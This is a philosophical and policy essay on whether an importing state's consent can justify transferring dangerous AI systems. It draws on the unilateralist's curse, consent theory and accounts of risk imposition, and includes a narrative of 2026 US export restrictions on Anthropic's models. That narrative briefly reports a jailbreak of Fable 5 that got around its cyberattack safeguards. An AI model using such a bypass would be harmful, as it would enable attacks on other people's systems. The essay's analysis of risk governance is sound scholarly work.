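A state can agree to a bad transfer without being selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can act without the others. Each agent estimates the value of the action with some random error. If the action is harmful, it will still happen if just one agent is too optimistic about it, and this becomes more likely as the number of agents grows. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

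If each of N agents has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose that 20 governments consider importing an AI system that would do more harm than good, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly agreeing. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one agrees is about 64 per cent.

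This matters most for harms that a single careless recipient can cause, such as a pandemic that spreads from one country to all others. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar case in which any of 20 technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, and one does so although the other 19 decide against it. They also point out that leaving such decisions to national law only moves the problem to the level of nations, because the nation with the most favourable estimate of the action's value is the most likely to allow it. Importer consent has the same weakness when the harm can spread worldwide.

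The curse and the incentive problem need different remedies. Better evidence would reduce the governments' errors, but it wouldn't help with a government that correctly estimates the harm and counts only 2 per cent of it. That government would decide differently if it cared about foreigners, though a government that does care can still misread a safety test. In practice the two problems probably occur together, since a government with a lot to gain has less reason to look hard for flaws in a reassuring report.

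The 64 per cent figure is correct only if the governments' errors are independent, which is doubtful for AI because most of them would rely on the same supplier's documents and the same few outside tests. If they all adopted one report's conclusion, and the report had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that any government wrongly agreed would be only 5 per cent, but if one did, all 20 would.

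A more realistic case lies between these extremes. Say there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared evidence is misleading. Each government has a 32 per cent chance of wrongly agreeing if it is, and a 2 per cent chance if it isn't. Each government's overall chance of error is still 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one agrees falls from 64 to about 40 per cent. When the evidence is misleading, though, an average of more than six governments agree. Shared errors therefore make it less likely that any state imports a dangerous system, but more likely that many states do so together. That is an improvement if a single copy is enough to cause the disaster, but less of an improvement if the danger grows with the number of copies.

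The 64 per cent figure also leaves out the exporting state. An importing state needs a supplier, unlike a nation with its own sulphate programme. If the exporting government made a separate assessment that applied to all 20 recipients, also with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving, the probability of a bad transfer would drop from 64 to about 3 per cent. This is a strong argument for a second check, but it holds only if the exporting government's error is independent of the importing governments' errors and if the exporting government counts the harm to third states. A government that depends on the supplier's tests and welcomes its export earnings may meet neither condition.

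Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this situation should become less willing to act alone, whether by sharing information, deferring to a group decision, or adjusting their own judgement. To adjust its judgement, an agent should ask how far it would trust its estimate if everyone else's were lower. In one version of their model, the action's true value and the agents' errors both have a standard deviation of 1. An agent that would otherwise act on any estimate above zero should then act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two agents, or above 1 if there are four. By the same reasoning, a government that finds itself the only one willing to import a system should consider whether the others noticed something it missed.

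The curse works in reverse when any one party can block an action. If 20 states each had a veto over a beneficial transfer, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly using it, the chance that at least one would block the transfer would be 64 per cent. Giving every third state a veto would therefore make harmful transfers less likely to go ahead, but would also block more beneficial ones.

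Researchers disagree about how often the curse does damage in practice. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, accepts the argument in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) but thinks that institutions often limit the harm. He thinks a single city is very unlikely to start cooling the planet over the world's objections, because international negotiations make the parties exchange information and estimates before anyone acts. He sees more danger where the risk is a small chance of an extreme loss, where regulation is weak, or where the technology is new, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. The existing treaties fit his argument fairly well. Rotterdam's expert committee and Cartagena's shared database give importing states a common source of information, but AI imports have no equivalent.

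A deeper objection is that many past advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether discouraging such people would have made the past better. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents on the Vietnam War that most colleagues with access would presumably have kept secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, treats their admission as evidence against the whole argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that a bias towards it did some good. The objection is strong for leaks and inventions, where there is usually time to recover from a mistake. It is much weaker for catastrophic risk, because a long record of useful unilateral acts can't show that the world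 would survive a rare disastrous one.

### The US order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's AI models, and allied leaders looked for ways to regain access. One, Mythos 5, is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The other, Fable 5, was a version for the general public with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Before the order, according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*, Anthropic had given selected power, water, healthcare, communications and other organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos so that they could scan their own systems for weaknesses.

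Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June. On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before supplying either model to any foreign destination or any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own employees. The company switched both models off for everyone because, as S&P Global explains, it could not easily separate American users from foreign ones on that scale.

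Only some of the officials' suspicions are public. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick mentioned in his letter the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. An unnamed source told Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. It is unclear which group this was or how it got in, and an Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised the matter in their talks about the order.

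The other concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had received a warning about one for Fable 5, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the risk minor and refused to fix the jailbreak. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

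In terms of the incentive model, Anthropic was arguing that L was small, because attackers could get the same ability elsewhere if Fable 5 were withdrawn. The company had a commercial interest in saying so. An open letter supporting its position, signed by more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, is better evidence, though the signatories could not have known everything the government knew. The public record is not enough to determine whether the order was a sensible precaution or an overreaction.

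The order also tested the exporting state's legal power to refuse. An export control expert quoted by Reuters said the Commerce Department had never before used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Other specialists doubted that the power applied, because customers use these models over a network and the export regulations don't control remote access. Anthropic complied anyway, and foreign users lost access to the models the same night.

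Allied governments reacted as recipients with something to lose. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the European Union had negotiated for weeks and had only just been offered access to Mythos when the order took it away. Fortune (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and said it would be wrong not to diversify.

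Accounts differ on whether Britain asked for an exemption. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House, and that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of success. But Starmer's spokesman told Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to the Russian site vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026). The accounts of lobbying rest largely on unnamed sources, and the denial is reported second-hand, so the request is plausible but unconfirmed.

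Several countries showed their wish for access more openly at the G7 summit in Evian-les-Bains, France. At and around the opening dinner on 15 June, their representatives discussed wider access with US officials, mainly Lutnick. Diplomats told reporters that a scheme might let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use the most advanced American models. According to Republic World, the purpose is to strengthen cyber defences against rivals such as China.

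On 17 June the French president, Emmanuel Macron, led talks on the idea with other leaders and technology executives, and planned to press for European access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Those at the lunch broadly agreed to work together but apparently had no direct confrontation over the order. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told POLITICO that the suspension "wasn't addressed head-on" (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026).

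The United States relaxed the order in stages, starting with its own organisations. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, many of them large corporations (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). In a letter that day, Lutnick said that his department had assessed the "diversion risks" and that he found the safeguards appropriate (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 was back in use worldwide the next day, while Anthropic worked with the government to widen access to Mythos 5, including to foreign partners.

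The restrictions continued in practice after the order ended. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic left the UK's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing for the first time when it launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the White House has asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until US agencies have tested them, and that Anthropic appears to have complied. The institute could still test some leading models and had examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

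These events support one part of the incentive model. Governments valued the models enough to seek access while the exporting state was warning of danger, so a rule that relied on recipients to refuse would probably have stopped very little. The events are weaker evidence than a real consent decision, because no government had to approve an import. Anthropic was selling Fable 5 directly to users in many countries, and the allies were trying to undo a refusal by the exporting state.

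The allies were not necessarily reckless to ask for access. The organisations that had used Mythos abroad were looking for security flaws in their own hospitals' and utilities' systems, and fixing a flaw in shared software also protects people in other countries. The European Union wanted access partly to study what the model could do. A government that counted every country's losses might have made the same request if it believed that defenders would gain more than attackers. Distinguishing it from a government that counted only its own losses would require a case in which the importing country got the benefit and other countries faced the main danger.

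When a model is used for defence, the importing state's benefit also depends on what other states have. If a hostile state already has a model that finds software flaws, refusing a similar one leaves a country's own flaws open for longer, so B rises. Chatham House expects a trusted partner scheme to increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries with access and countries without it. A third state might therefore ask for the model too, rather than for a right to stop its neighbour from getting it. Each request could be sensible, but together they could spread a dangerous system more widely than any of the governments would have chosen.

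The US refusals followed American interests. Lutnick was concerned about foreign military intelligence, and a US official quoted by Mint said the request to withhold models from the UK institute was made because American systems needed to be secured before partners received the models. Keeping a hacking tool from a hostile intelligence service may also protect many other countries. But a government acting for these reasons would have little reason to refuse a transfer that endangered only third states, and it might refuse a useful one to preserve its own lead. Carney's advice to diversify suggests another limit, because an ally that builds its own model no longer needs American permission, and the states exposed to that model lose whatever protection an American refusal gave them.

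## Whose claims a recipient's consent can waive

A surgeon who cuts a patient open without her consent commits an assault. If she consents, he may operate, because she has waived, or given up, her claim against being cut. A claim here is a right that puts someone else under a duty. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defines valid consent as consent that successfully waives a right. But the patient waives only her own claims, so if anaesthetic gas leaks into the next ward, the people there can complain just as much as if she had never consented.

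In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) imagines someone telling you that, for her part, you are free to assassinate the President. Thomson suggests that the speaker may have given you permission, but only as regards herself. The President's claim not to be killed is as strong as before. Similarly, an importing state's agreement to a dangerous AI system can settle what the supplier owes that state, but it doesn't settle other states' claims unless they have authorized the importing state to waive them.

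### Pressure, ignorance and lack of standing

Consent can fail because the person was pressured, didn't know enough, or had no right to give up the claim. Medical ethics has concentrated on pressure and ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, writers since the 1970s have tried to work out when a patient's consent is sufficiently capacitated, informed and voluntary. They could mostly assume that the patient had the right to consent, since the treatment was on the patient's own body.

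Philosophers disagree about how much pressure invalidates consent. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, holds that coercion, undue influence, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage all do. Thomson's test excludes less. She thinks that consent given because a person has few good alternatives or little information still counts, unless whoever receives the consent is at fault for that person's situation. For example, a man who gets a woman's agreement by holding a gun to her head, or by lying about her children's health, gets no permission.

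The two tests can give different results for AI. Suppose a government buys a hacking system because a hostile neighbour already has one. It has little choice, but the supplier didn't create the threat, so its consent is valid on Thomson's test. It might not be valid on Simmons's list if the supplier used the government's fear to extract terms that no calm buyer would accept. If the supplier hides a bad safety test result, the consent is invalid under both. If the supplier honestly missed a dangerous capability, the consent would still be valid on Thomson's test, even though the government misunderstood what it was agreeing to.

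An importing state's eagerness is a reason to check whether it is under pressure or poorly informed. It doesn't prove either, since a government can want something badly for good reasons and know what it is getting. A state that has tested the system for a year, has other suppliers to choose from and has no hostile neighbours can give free and informed consent. Even so, it can't waive the claims of a hospital in another country, just as a well-informed patient can't consent on behalf of another patient. More time, better data and fairer terms would fix pressure and ignorance, but the importer would still lack standing to waive those claims, and the consent would have to come from somebody else.

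### The argument in three premises

The case against relying on the importing state's consent can be set out as follows:

1. Consent waives only claims that the consenter holds or may waive for others.
2. Third states and their people hold their own claims against having serious risk imposed on them.
3. They have not authorised the importing state to waive those claims.

The importing state's consent does not waive third states' claims. These states have claims against both parties to the transfer, because by consenting, the importing state both accepts a risk for itself and helps impose one on them.

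The first premise is hard to deny, but it can be challenged in two ways. One is to argue that sovereignty settles the matter, but a state's power to decide what enters its territory is different from a power to permit risks to other states. Similarly, a landowner can admit a visitor to her field, so that he isn't trespassing, but she can't give him permission to shoot across the hedge onto her neighbour's land.

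The other objection is that people sometimes waive claims for others without any authorisation. A parent can agree to a child's operation although the child never authorised her to. This shows that the third premise is slightly too narrow. It needs to be that the importing state has neither authorisation from outsiders nor any other role that lets it decide for them. Parents have such a role because a small child can't judge for itself and the parent is responsible for its welfare. Third states have governments of their own, and nobody has made the importing state responsible for their people.

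### Does a risk wrong anyone if nothing happens?

The second premise is the most disputed. If an importing state runs a dangerous system for ten years and nothing goes wrong, it is not obvious what a fisherman on another continent has lost.

In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson accepts that we have a claim against others that they not cause us harm, even when they are not at fault. She is much less sure that we have a further claim against the mere risk of harm. Her earlier essay *Imposing Risks* (1986) draws a similar line. In it, she imagines turning on her stove and so accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She holds that she ought not to have caused the death, but that it was permissible to turn on the stove.

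Thomson's main example is a man clearing his land who throws a log into the highway. A passer-by sees it in time and is unharmed. If every imposed risk infringes a claim, the man has infringed the claims of everyone who might conceivably have tripped, including someone in Hong Kong who could have changed his plans and flown in. Thomson would rather avoid that result. Counting only high risks doesn't help much, because the log could have caused a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, so there is no one harm at stake and no single figure for the size of the risk.

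But Thomson thinks imposing a risk can be wrong even if no harm results. In her view, if she plays Russian roulette on a man who never finds out, and the chamber is empty, she has still acted wrongly, because she imposed a high risk of harm on him and nothing in the circumstances made that permissible. This explanation doesn't require him to have a claim against her.

If Thomson is right, the second premise fails for risks that never materialise, but this helps the importing state very little. Where there is no claim, nobody can waive one, so the importing state's agreement does not excuse the risk any more than a bystander's agreement would excuse the Russian roulette. If the disaster does happen, its victims had a claim against being harmed, and they never waived it.

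Oberdiek (2017), in *Imposing Risk*, defends the stronger view that there is a right against risk imposition itself. He argues that people have an interest in having enough safe options to plan their own lives, and that imposing a risk can set back this interest even when no injury follows. Someone who lays traps in a field leaves others with fewer places to walk, whether or not anyone steps in one. He measures the risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have, so whoever laid a trap isn't excused because it happened to be broken.

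Critics doubt that the safe options have gone. A reviewer of Oberdiek's earlier work, writing on Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, objects that risk "limits" someone only metaphorically if the person is unaware of the risk and unharmed by it. Rowe, in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, also argues that risks defined by a reasonable person's evidence are not harms. The objection has force against a secret risk that never causes harm, but less against a risk that people know about. A hospital that learns of a powerful hacking system across the border may take its records off the network, and so lose something even if no attack comes. This is a problem for Oberdiek because the loss comes from knowing about the risk, yet the people it is hidden from seem to have been treated worse.

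A further difficulty is deciding how large a risk must be before people have a right against it. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, points out that making toast exposes the neighbours to a tiny chance of dying in a fire, and nobody thinks they have a right that the toast not be made. A threshold would exclude such tiny risks, but it could also exclude wrongful ones. Playing Russian roulette for fun is still wrong with a revolver picked at random from 100,000, only one of them loaded, even though the risk is below one in 500,000.

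Spreading a risk over many people causes another problem for thresholds. Smith takes up an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, in which a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour or in a river. Dumping it in the pond would expose the neighbour to a one-in-a-thousand risk of harm, while dumping it in the river would expose each of a million people downstream to a one-in-a-million risk. If the threshold lies between those figures, dumping in the pond infringes a right but dumping in the river does not. Yet if the million risks are independent, the chance that dumping in the river harms somebody is a little under two in three.

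Catastrophic risk from AI supply is spread even more thinly. Suppose one transfer creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that would kill one person in a thousand worldwide, so each person's added risk of death is 1 in 10 million. Shrader-Frechette (1991) reports in *Risk and Rationality* that US regulators typically didn't require a technology to be made safer unless it raised the public's yearly risk of death by more than one in a million. By that standard, no individual abroad could object to the transfer. But the pandemic would kill about 8 million people, so the expected toll is about 800 deaths.

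In Smith's account, McCarthy drops the threshold: any imposed risk infringes a right, but a good enough reason can make the infringement permissible. Smith finds this jarring, since making toast would then infringe the neighbours' rights and wanting toast would be enough to override them. Another solution for third states is to let the state hold a claim on behalf of its whole population. Theories that give rights only to individuals don't allow such a claim, but governments already complain to one another for their people collectively. Under a threshold for the whole population, 800 expected deaths would count as serious.

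The second premise therefore still holds for serious risks, though in a form that doesn't require showing that each foreigner has been wronged. It is weaker when the harm depends on a criminal's choice to misuse what was transferred, because the supplier and the importing state have then only provided the opportunity. How much weaker depends on how likely the misuse was and how easily they could have prevented it. A shop that sells kitchen knives isn't responsible for a stabbing, but a government that leaves the weights of a model that can break into networks on a poorly guarded server is partly responsible if a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital and the hospital loses its records.

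### Have third states already agreed?

Third states rarely tell an importing government explicitly that it may accept risks for them, but someone might infer that permission from their conduct. Thomson describes a kind of consent that could grant it. If you tell a friend to dispose of your salad as he likes, he can eat it or give it to a third person, who will then own it. A state could similarly give another state the power to decide on its behalf.

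A state doesn't usually waive its claims over harm from another state's imports by joining a treaty. A party to the Basel Convention accepts that the importing state decides whether to take a shipment of waste, but it doesn't accept contamination of its own groundwater. The parties to the Cartagena Protocol expressly kept a right to be warned and consulted when an organism threatens to spread to them. An AI treaty could include a waiver, in an article where each member accepts the risks of systems that other members import under agreed safeguards. The waiver would bind only the members and cover only the risks the treaty described.

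Much the same is true of an alliance. If several allies appoint one member to buy AI systems for all of them, that member can commit the others by signing, within the terms they set. Allies do not make such an appointment just by promising to defend one another. Similarly, the governments that sought access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 did not, by doing so, agree to whatever any other government might do with those models.

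A third state's own purchase of a similar system is better evidence of a waiver. That state exposes others to much the same risk, so it has weak grounds to object when they expose it in return. Some theorists of accident law argue that people who impose equal risks on each other have waived their claims, because each has given up a little security in return for a freedom. This reasoning holds only to the extent that the risks match. A health ministry that rents restricted access to scan its own hospitals for flaws hasn't accepted the risk from a neighbouring state that holds the weights with the safeguards removed. A state that buys a system only because its neighbour has one is protecting itself, so its purchase is hard to read as approval of the neighbour's.

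### Explosives in a terraced house

The same question arises on a smaller scale when a friend asks a householder to store a crate of quarry explosives in her cellar for a month. Her house shares walls with her neighbours' houses. She knows what is in the crate, is under no pressure, and agrees. If the crate goes off and wrecks her kitchen, she can't say that the friend wronged her by bringing it. Her neighbours can still say that both she and the friend wronged them.

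Suppose the friend puts a note about the crate through each neighbour's door and nobody answers. The neighbours can now sleep elsewhere or ring the fire brigade, so he has treated them better than if he had kept quiet, but they haven't agreed to the risk by reading about it. If he had falsely described the contents as fireworks and the neighbour at number 10 had agreed, her consent would be invalid because she didn't know what she was agreeing to. If she agreed to the actual contents, she would waive her own claim but not that of the neighbour at number 14. A tenant who later moves into number 14, knowing about the crate and paying a lower rent because of it, has come close to accepting the risk, provided that she could have lived somewhere else. States don't have that choice, because a country can't relocate to avoid a pandemic.

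Suppose the neighbours also benefit, because the friend needs the explosives to break up a boulder that hangs over the whole terrace. This gives the friend a good reason to keep them close by, perhaps good enough to justify it. But the neighbour at number 10 hasn't waived any claim just by living under the boulder. It would be different if she asked for and took a share of the storage fee, knowing what it was for, because she would then have struck a bargain. Similarly, a third state hasn't waived its claims just because an AI system in a neighbouring state makes its software safer. If it negotiated a payment for bearing the risk, it would have less to complain about.

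Last, suppose number 14 also keeps a crate of explosives. He can hardly insist that the friend remove his if the two crates are alike. (This looks more like losing the right to complain than like consenting, but the effect for the friend is much the same.) If number 14's crate holds only a few flares and the friend's could bring down the row, the friend still needs his agreement to the extra risk. Number 10, who keeps no explosives, has waived nothing, and she now lives near two crates, either of which could set off the other. Number 14's children never chose to keep explosives either, and their father's choice probably doesn't count against them.

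### Whether a government can consent for its own people

The children are in a similar position to a population whose government has bought a dangerous system. Even the assumption made so far, that the importing state can at least waive its own people's claims, is open to question.

Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher of science, considered this question for hazardous technology sent to poorer countries. In one of her cases, Amatex, a Pennsylvania firm, closed its American asbestos plants and opened others just across the border in Mexico. Mexico had no rules protecting workers from asbestos. Nobody monitored the dust or told the employees about the danger, and they wore no respirators. In another case, a Colorado company offered the president of Sierra Leone up to $25 million to take millions of tons of toxic waste.

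Defenders of such deals say that the recipients agreed, and that overruling them would insult their independence. Shrader-Frechette replies that this defense holds only if the workers knew how likely and how severe the harm was and freely chose the job, and if the governments that allowed the imports also gave free and informed consent. She doubts that either condition is met. Drawing on John Rawls, she asks whether the background conditions for a fair choice were present, such as other available jobs and employers who don't coerce. The people who most need dangerous work usually lack such alternatives, and often lack the schooling or local pressure groups that might help them learn what they are handling.

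Her requirement is much stricter than Thomson's. Amatex didn't cause Mexican unemployment, so on Thomson's test the lack of other jobs wouldn't by itself void a worker's consent. Amatex's silence about the asbestos probably would, because the company was at fault for that.

Her discussion of pesticides raises a problem that better information wouldn't solve. Between 50 and 70 per cent of the pesticides used in poorer countries went on export crops. The labourers who breathed them in rarely ate the crops, and the foreign currency tended to pay for luxury goods, offices and hotels that mainly benefited richer city dwellers. A government close to this richer group could agree to the import with full knowledge and no pressure, and still be trading away the health of others who got almost nothing in return. The same could happen with AI if a security ministry wanted a system and the country's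 poorly protected clinics were most likely to suffer if someone misused it.

If consent by a government required every citizen's free and informed agreement, no government could approve a landfill or an airport. Shrader-Frechette herself notes that such agreement is rare even in rich countries. After a fire spread toxic coolant through a state office building in Binghamton, New York, officials reopened the contaminated garage because parking was short, and withheld what they knew about the tests. So either nearly all public decisions about risk are illegitimate, or a government's authority must rest on something other than individual waivers.

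On Thomson's account, people who have a voice in how they are governed give their government powers, including the power to change some of their rights. She proposes that a society's legitimate lawmaker can take away a privilege people would have even without law, provided it acts permissibly in doing so, and she finds a similar principle plausible for claims. The lawmaker needn't make the best possible choice, but a gross injustice would fall outside its power. By this standard, an elected government can accept a moderate risk for its people after open debate, even if a minority objects. A ruler who takes $25 million to bury poison near villages that had no say cannot accept that risk for the villagers. An elected government probably can't put nearly all of a serious risk on one group and give it nothing in return, either.

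It is less clear whether any government could accept a real chance of mass death for its whole population. Simmons notes that most legal systems refuse to enforce agreements to be enslaved or killed, and that one explanation is that nobody can give such rights away. But governments run some risk of mass death whenever they keep nuclear weapons or go to war, and many people think they sometimes may. Nobody has settled how large a risk a government may accept for its population.

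Thomson's conditions are more decisive for people abroad. Voters in a third state can't elect or remove the importing government, so it is not their lawmaker. Even a perfectly democratic importing state has no more power to waive their claims than a dictatorship.

### What an unwaived claim leaves open

A transfer may still be permissible when a third state has not waived its claim, because something more important can outweigh the claim. Smith explains McCarthy's view with the example of a man who falls suddenly ill and can save his life only by taking a drug from someone else's large stock, with no time to ask. The owner has not waived his right, and the man infringes it by taking the drug, but most people would say that he may take it. Oberdiek also discusses justifiable risking in a separate chapter from the right against risking.

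If reasons other than consent can justify exposing third states to an AI system, those states may still be owed compensation. Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, considers the view that rights are not absolute but that every infringement creates a duty to compensate. On this view, the man who took the drug should pay for it when he recovers. Similarly, the supplier and the importing state would owe third states compensation for the risk itself, even in years when no harm occurred.

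## When risk may be imposed on states that have not consented

People routinely impose risks on strangers without asking them. A driver slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die, an airliner could crash into the house of someone who has never flown, and a factory's fumes reach people who don't buy its products. If drivers, airlines and factories needed the consent of everyone they exposed to risk, nearly all of them would have to stop. A principle that would forbid driving can't be right, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to require third states' consent to AI supply.

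Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes how such a principle would work in practice. One resident could veto her neighbour's car, the neighbour could veto the coal fire that heats her house, and soon everyone would have blocked everyone else. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, finds it plausible at first glance that a right against harm comes with a right against the risk of harm. But he too thinks such a right, if unqualified, would have entirely implausible consequences in a technological society.

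Hansson has also argued that informed consent suits individual patients but not collective risks. The planners of a chemical plant, unlike a surgeon, can't list everyone they might harm, since they don't know whom a leak would reach. A patient who refuses stops only her own operation, but if residents could refuse in the same way, one of them could stop the plant for a whole region. His main objection is that people asked for consent can only accept or reject a finished plan, when they should have helped work out the alternatives. He allows that consent may still suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees.

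These points apply unevenly to states. There are only about 200 governments, and any of them can contact another's foreign ministry, whereas a driver can't contact every pedestrian in town. It is harder to know which ministries to contact, since people who misuse an AI system may choose their targets later. Vetoes are as troublesome for states as for residents, because one government could block a transfer that would help all the rest. The complaint about finished plans is the strongest, and it applies to importer consent as well. A third state may care more about whether its neighbour gets the weights or only restricted hosted access than about whether it gets an AI system at all, and the supplier and buyer will usually have settled the type of access before anyone sends a notice.

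So a risk can be permissible even though some of the people exposed to it never agreed. Hansson calls the question of which risks are permissible the exemption problem. He starts from a presumption that nobody may expose others to risk, and asks what overrides it.

### The small-state case

Suppose an exporting state licenses an AI system to a country of 50 million people, whose government agrees to the import. Hospitals there use it to save 50 lives a year. A neighboring state of 2 million people has no access to the system. Each year, the importing state's use of the system adds a 1 in a million chance of a catastrophe that would kill half the neighboring state's people and nobody else.

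The expected toll is one death a year. The annual risk of death rises by 1 in 2 million for each resident of the small state and falls by 1 in a million for each resident of the importing state. Nobody could calculate these figures for a real AI system, but they make it easier to see where the main accounts of permissible risk disagree.

### A threshold for negligible risks

The simplest account sets a level below which a risk needs no special justification. This is appealing in practice because defending every tiny risk would take up most of people's time. According to Hansson, the most common proposals for risks of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He presents these as levels that people accept, which doesn't show that people should accept them.

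The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), doubts that a theory of rights can supply such a level. Traditional theories hold that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. Since they set no minimum for a harm that is certain, they have no obvious way to set one for a harm that is only possible. A regulator can still pick a level, but will have to base it on something other than people's rights.

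In the small-state case, much also depends on how the regulator counts risk. A yearly risk of 1 in 2 million passes the stricter of the common limits if the limit applies to each year. Over an 80-year life, the same risk adds up to about 1 in 25,000, which fails both. An exporting state could also divide a large risk among many licences. A hundred licences that each added a 1 in a million yearly chance of catastrophe would together add about 1 in 10,000 a year. Nozick notes that banning every act in a dangerous total would be needlessly strict, but that somebody has to choose which acts to allow, and people without a common government have nobody to do it. States are in much the same position because they have no common government either.

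Someone also has to measure the risk. Hansson notes that studies of disease can reliably detect an added risk only if it is at least about a tenth of the existing one. For a common fatal illness, an added lifetime risk of 1 in 100 may be too small to detect, although it is far above the levels people accept. The risk of an AI catastrophe is even harder to measure, because there is no series of past cases to count. If the true yearly chance in the small-state case were 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the official figure, there would still be a 99 per cent chance of ten years without a catastrophe.

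A risk threshold is useful for AI supply mainly where the system can do very little. It could justify restricted hosted access for sorting benefit claims. It is of little use for a general-purpose model with its safeguards removed, because the risk estimate to be compared with the threshold is a guess.

### Compensation

The importing state might instead pay for the risk it imposes. Nozick says that a person is fully compensated for an act if he ends up no worse off than if it had never happened, and it is hard to see what he could then complain about. Nozick also discusses airport noise. Making airlines pay for soundproofing and for the fall in house prices treats homeowners fairly. It also tests whether the flights are worth the noise, because they will continue only if passengers value them enough to cover the cost.

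Nozick nevertheless rejects a general rule that people may do as they like to others provided they pay. He imagines someone announcing that he may break your arm next month and will give you $2,000 if he does. You might think $2,000 fair for an arm broken in an accident, but you would still spend the month afraid. Anyone he threatened but didn't injure would be frightened too, and would get nothing. Some injuries may also be impossible to compensate for with money. And full compensation leaves the victim no better off than before, so the person who imposes the harm keeps the whole gain.

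Nozick contrasts full compensation with market compensation, which is usually higher because it is the price the two parties would have agreed on if they had negotiated first. Suppose both governments in the small-state case value preventing a death at $10 million. The small state's expected loss is then $10 million a year, or $5 per resident, and the importing state's gain is $500 million. If the residents care only about their expected loss, $10 million is full compensation, and paying it leaves the importing state $490 million better off. A negotiated price could lie anywhere between $10 million and $500 million. Nozick says the best way to discover such a price is to let the negotiation happen.

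He would allow people to pay afterwards, without prior agreement, only where that agreement is impossible or very costly to get, for example because nobody can predict who the victim will be. A driver can use this excuse, but an importing state knows which neighbour it is endangering and can contact that neighbour's government. The importing state would have a better excuse if the system endangered every state, because it would need some 200 agreements and the last few governments could demand almost any price.

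Nozick considers banning risky acts, compensating only the people they actually harm, or compensating everyone exposed to the risk. Compensating only the victims is much cheaper to administer, but in the small-state case it would mean finding $10 trillion after the catastrophe, which a country of 50 million people almost certainly couldn't do. Compensation can therefore justify AI supply only if everyone exposed is paid in advance, preferably at a price the small state helped to set.

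By Nozick's reasoning, the small state wouldn't have to pay for refusing the risk. He suggests that people who forbid someone an ordinary and important activity because it is especially dangerous when he does it, as when they stop an epileptic from driving, should compensate him for the disadvantage. But he thinks residents owe nothing to a manufacturer whom they stop from using a very risky process near their homes, and an AI system that could kill a million people next door is much more like that process than like the epileptic's driving.

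### Fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own answer to the exemption problem starts from the rule that a benefit must outweigh any risk. That rule alone would let one person bear a risk for someone else's benefit. But if the benefit must go to the person exposed, pedestrians could forbid strangers to drive, since a stranger's journey does nothing for them. Hansson therefore considers the whole practice, in which each resident accepts some danger from other people's cars and gets the use of roads in return. People can also trade different risks. For example, someone may live near a factory whose product he doesn't use, and use the product of another factory near someone else's home.

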